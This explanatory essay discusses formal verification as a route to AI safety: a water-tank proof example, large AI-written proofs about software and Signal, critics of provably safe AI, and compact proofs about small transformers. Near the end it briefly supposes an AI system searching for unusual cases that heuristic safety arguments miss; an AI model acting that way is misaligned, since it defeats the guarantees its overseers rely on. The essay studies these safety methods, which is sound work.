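A small example shows which of these things a person has to understand. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a water tank that holds 100 units. In the world model, at most 20 units flow in per hour, and an open drain removes 30 per hour. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The tank starts at 60 or lower. At the start of each hour, the controller reads the level and opens the drain for that hour if the level is above 60.

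The proof has two cases. If the level is at most 60, it is at most 80 an hour later. If the level is above 60, more water drains out than flows in, so the level falls. The level therefore never exceeds 80.

Someone has to understand the specification, because a controller that always leaves the drain open would also meet it but make the tank useless. Someone also has to understand the world model. If a storm brings in 35 units an hour, the level will keep rising even with the drain open, and the proof will still be valid but no longer apply to this tank. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that nobody needs to follow the proof as long as the specification and the world model are correct.

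The proof becomes useful to people when something changes. If the inflow rises to 25, a reader who knows the argument can see that the level stays at or below 85, and that the tank is safe up to an inflow of 30, the most the drain can keep up with. If the sensor begins to report the level an hour late, the last reading could be 60 when the level is already 80. The controller would then leave the drain closed and the level would reach 100, leaving no margin.

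Someone who has only a certificate knows that the tank is safe when at most 20 units flow in and the sensor is on time. They don't know how much margin there is, or which assumption matters most. If an assumption fails and they notice, they can ask the AI system for a new proof. If it can deliver one in minutes, not understanding the old one matters little. But if the system can't find a new proof, they don't know whether the tank is unsafe or the proof is just hard to find.

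### 239 test programs that cannot crash

Most of the large results so far concern software, where the world model is a description of a computer. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into formal properties of compiled programs. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. A proof covers all of these inputs, of which a fuzz test can try only a tiny share.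 Claude wrote proofs for 239 test programs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

Nobody is likely to read the proofs, which have about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

The guarantee depends on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with fixed memory and a single-threaded program whose code is all in one file. OpenNET points out that the proofs don't cover problems with multiple threads, code that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. The specification is also narrow, so an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would pass unless the original test happened to check the picture.

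A reader learns from a successful proof that a particular program won't crash under certain conditions. That is valuable for code that opens files from strangers, but the reader doesn't learn what prevents the crash. People learned more from the bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A programmer can understand a bug like that and look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

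The lack of an explanation matters when the software changes. Each proof covers one compiled file. If a developer edits the source code, or compiles it for another type of processor, such as the type in most personal computers, the instructions change and someone has to run the prover again. A programmer who knew the code was safe because it checks a length before copying data could tell whether an edit affected that check. That knowledge would also carry over to other processors.

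Anthropic accepted this drawback so that it would have less to trust. Keles explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that a proof about machine code doesn't rely on the compiler or on a formal model of the programming language. The processor's behaviour is presumably simpler to describe than the language's.

Two other parts of the project had more demanding specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of Python's behavior. To compare the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known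 edge cases. The team needed these tests because the proof showed only that the interpreter follows the formal account, not that it behaves like the Python people use.

In November Google DeepMind published a similar project on Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the unmodified machine code of Signal's reference implementation. One of the properties proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. Kallel and El Louadi found a ratio of the same order in OpenAI's August release. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, while other agents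 wrote the proofs on their own.

### Objections to formal guarantees

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to name the properties that have been proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". Proofs need no outside review, but definitions, models and provers do, and an error in any of them can undermine a claim about all inputs. A bug report is a smaller claim that a person can check. Older verified systems such as the CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel earned trust partly because experts reviewed and built on them, and they still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software by a thousand, which leaves no time for that kind of scrutiny.

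At least one verification has already covered less than it seemed to. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and the firm Nethermind had formally verified all the core "chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The chips are components of this system, not physical devices. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, agrees that the work established strong security properties for certain parts, but also describes known limitations and further gaps found after the announcement.

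Other critics doubt that people can write the specification at all. Wayne (2026), who teaches and promotes TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a property must be defined before it can be verified. It is easy to state that at most one traffic light is ever green, but much harder to state that an AI system treats people well. Keles makes a similar point about software that people use directly, comparing it to a car seat. No formula defines a comfortable seat, whereas an engine has a clear job.

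Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They still value attempting to formalise, because it forces people and AI models to reason explicitly about assumptions. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a piece of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The Liquid Tensor Experiment supports their view of formalisation, but people did the reasoning there, whereas someone who types a couple of prompts leaves most of it to the model.

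*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more fundamental objections. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. A proof that relies on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and a design simple enough to prove safe might need an impossible amount of computing power. This resembles Fetzer's distinction between an algorithm and a physical machine. The paper also includes the objection that proving any non-trivial property of extremely complex systems is probably impossible.

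The software proofs of 2026 count against this last objection, since Signal and many of the fuzz-tested libraries are complex. But nobody designs the individual parts of a trained neural network to do definite jobs, as programmers do with the parts of software. Tegmark and Omohundro can answer that the proof should be about the system's actions, so its internal complexity doesn't matter.

That answer makes the world model more important. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely. This is believable for a processor, because engineers design it to behave as its manual describes. Goertzel's point about physics hardly affects that case. Nobody has a comparable model of how a society would respond to an AI system's plans. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that a developer who can't provide an adequate model shouldn't deploy the system. They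 also argue that guaranteed safe systems could remain competitive, which seems optimistic for any task where the developer must first model human behaviour.

### Compact proofs about small transformers

Proving something about a trained network itself is harder, and the idea that proof makes understanding unnecessary becomes doubtful there. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much understanding a network helps in proving that it works. Gross and Agrawal later took part in Anthropic's verification project.

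"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. The aim was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

Each proof has two parts. The first, written by people, shows that a program never returns a number higher than a model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on one model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The second part is by far the longer, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

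The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how the model works. It takes about 140 trillion operations, and each extra number in the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64, so the team could not run the proof for lists longer than four. A language model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs.

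To find shorter proofs, the team used mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's parameters what algorithm it follows. These models assign a weight to each of the four numbers and copy the one with the most weight. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1. Given 3, 7, 12 and 10, a typical model puts about 92% of the weight on 12. The order of the list hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and very few lists consist entirely of such small numbers.

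The first shortcut relies on the model combining the numbers by a weighted average, which means it can't do worse on a mixed list than on the worst of some simpler lists. To show that the model handles 5, 20, 9, 12 correctly, it is enough to check lists with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as 5, 20, 5, 12 and 9, 20, 9, 12. This reduces the number of cases from on the order of 64⁴ to on the order of 64³. Assuming the worst possible order reduces the work further.

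Still shorter proofs treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about the group, instead of checking each number separately. Some also replace parts of the model with simplified descriptions. The team compared 102 strategies in total. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained parameters |
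|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Smaller numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without regrouping sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Smaller numbers grouped, two parts simplified | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder error estimates | 4 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

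"Regrouping sums" keeps a proof from being needlessly pessimistic. Suppose a score has two parts that depend on the same number. If the number is 1, the parts are 0 and 10, and if it is 2, they are 10 and 0. The score is always 10, but a proof that adds the lowest value of each part gives a lower bound of 0. Moving the variation from one part into the other before taking the lowest values gives 10. Knowing where to do this requires knowing which parts of the model vary with which inputs.

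Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds because each simplified description leaves something out, and the proof must assume the worst about whatever is missing. A more accurate description weakens the bound less. Some of the proofs assume that a model's weighting follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight. These proofs gave higher bounds for models that fit this pattern more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds between models.

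The last column of the table gives the team's measure of understanding, which is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about the model's structure. The brute-force proof assumes nothing, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer parameters unexplained.

Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide mechanistic understanding. They have good evidence that short proofs require it. The shortcuts came from knowing how the models work, and the team couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because it hadn't worked out how the weights do the copying.

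The evidence that the proofs provide understanding is weaker. In one case, the team averaged out the direct influence of the last number on the output and found that the bound barely changed, which shows that this influence varies little. But the team acknowledges that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights. The number of unexplained parameters also doesn't measure what a reader can do after studying a proof.

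The colouring argument for the chessboard is far shorter than a search and just as conclusive. The shorter proofs about these models, however, can lose 30 percentage points or more of guaranteed accuracy, because the models only approximately "find the largest number and copy it". A guarantee of 70% would not reassure anyone about a model that is right 99.92% of the time.

The main obstacle to proving bounds for larger models is what the team calls structureless noise. A model's weighting comes from multiplying several tables of numbers. Each table is close to a simple pattern, and so is their product. But a proof that simplifies each table separately must allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the bound on accuracy is worthless. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random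 signs typically add up to about 10, but someone who can't rule out that all the signs agree has to allow for 100.

A network with many layers gives errors many more opportunities to combine. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short, understandable reason why these errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about what typically happens. That might work on larger models, but it would give up the certainty that makes proofs attractive for safety. The loss matters especially if an adversary or the AI system itself can look for unusual cases.

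The experiment was also small. The team confirmed the approach on 604 further models with lists of other lengths, but all had a single layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advances in mechanistic interpretability to help make provably safe systems routine. This experiment suggests that proofs about a network's own behaviour depend on such advances.

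Later researchers have treated compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation of a network into a program that computes a guaranteed bound on the network's performance, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A good explanation should give a high bound with little computation. The same test could apply to the rules that neurosymbolic methods extract from networks. If a rule sounds plausible but the network doesn't follow it, the bound will be poor.
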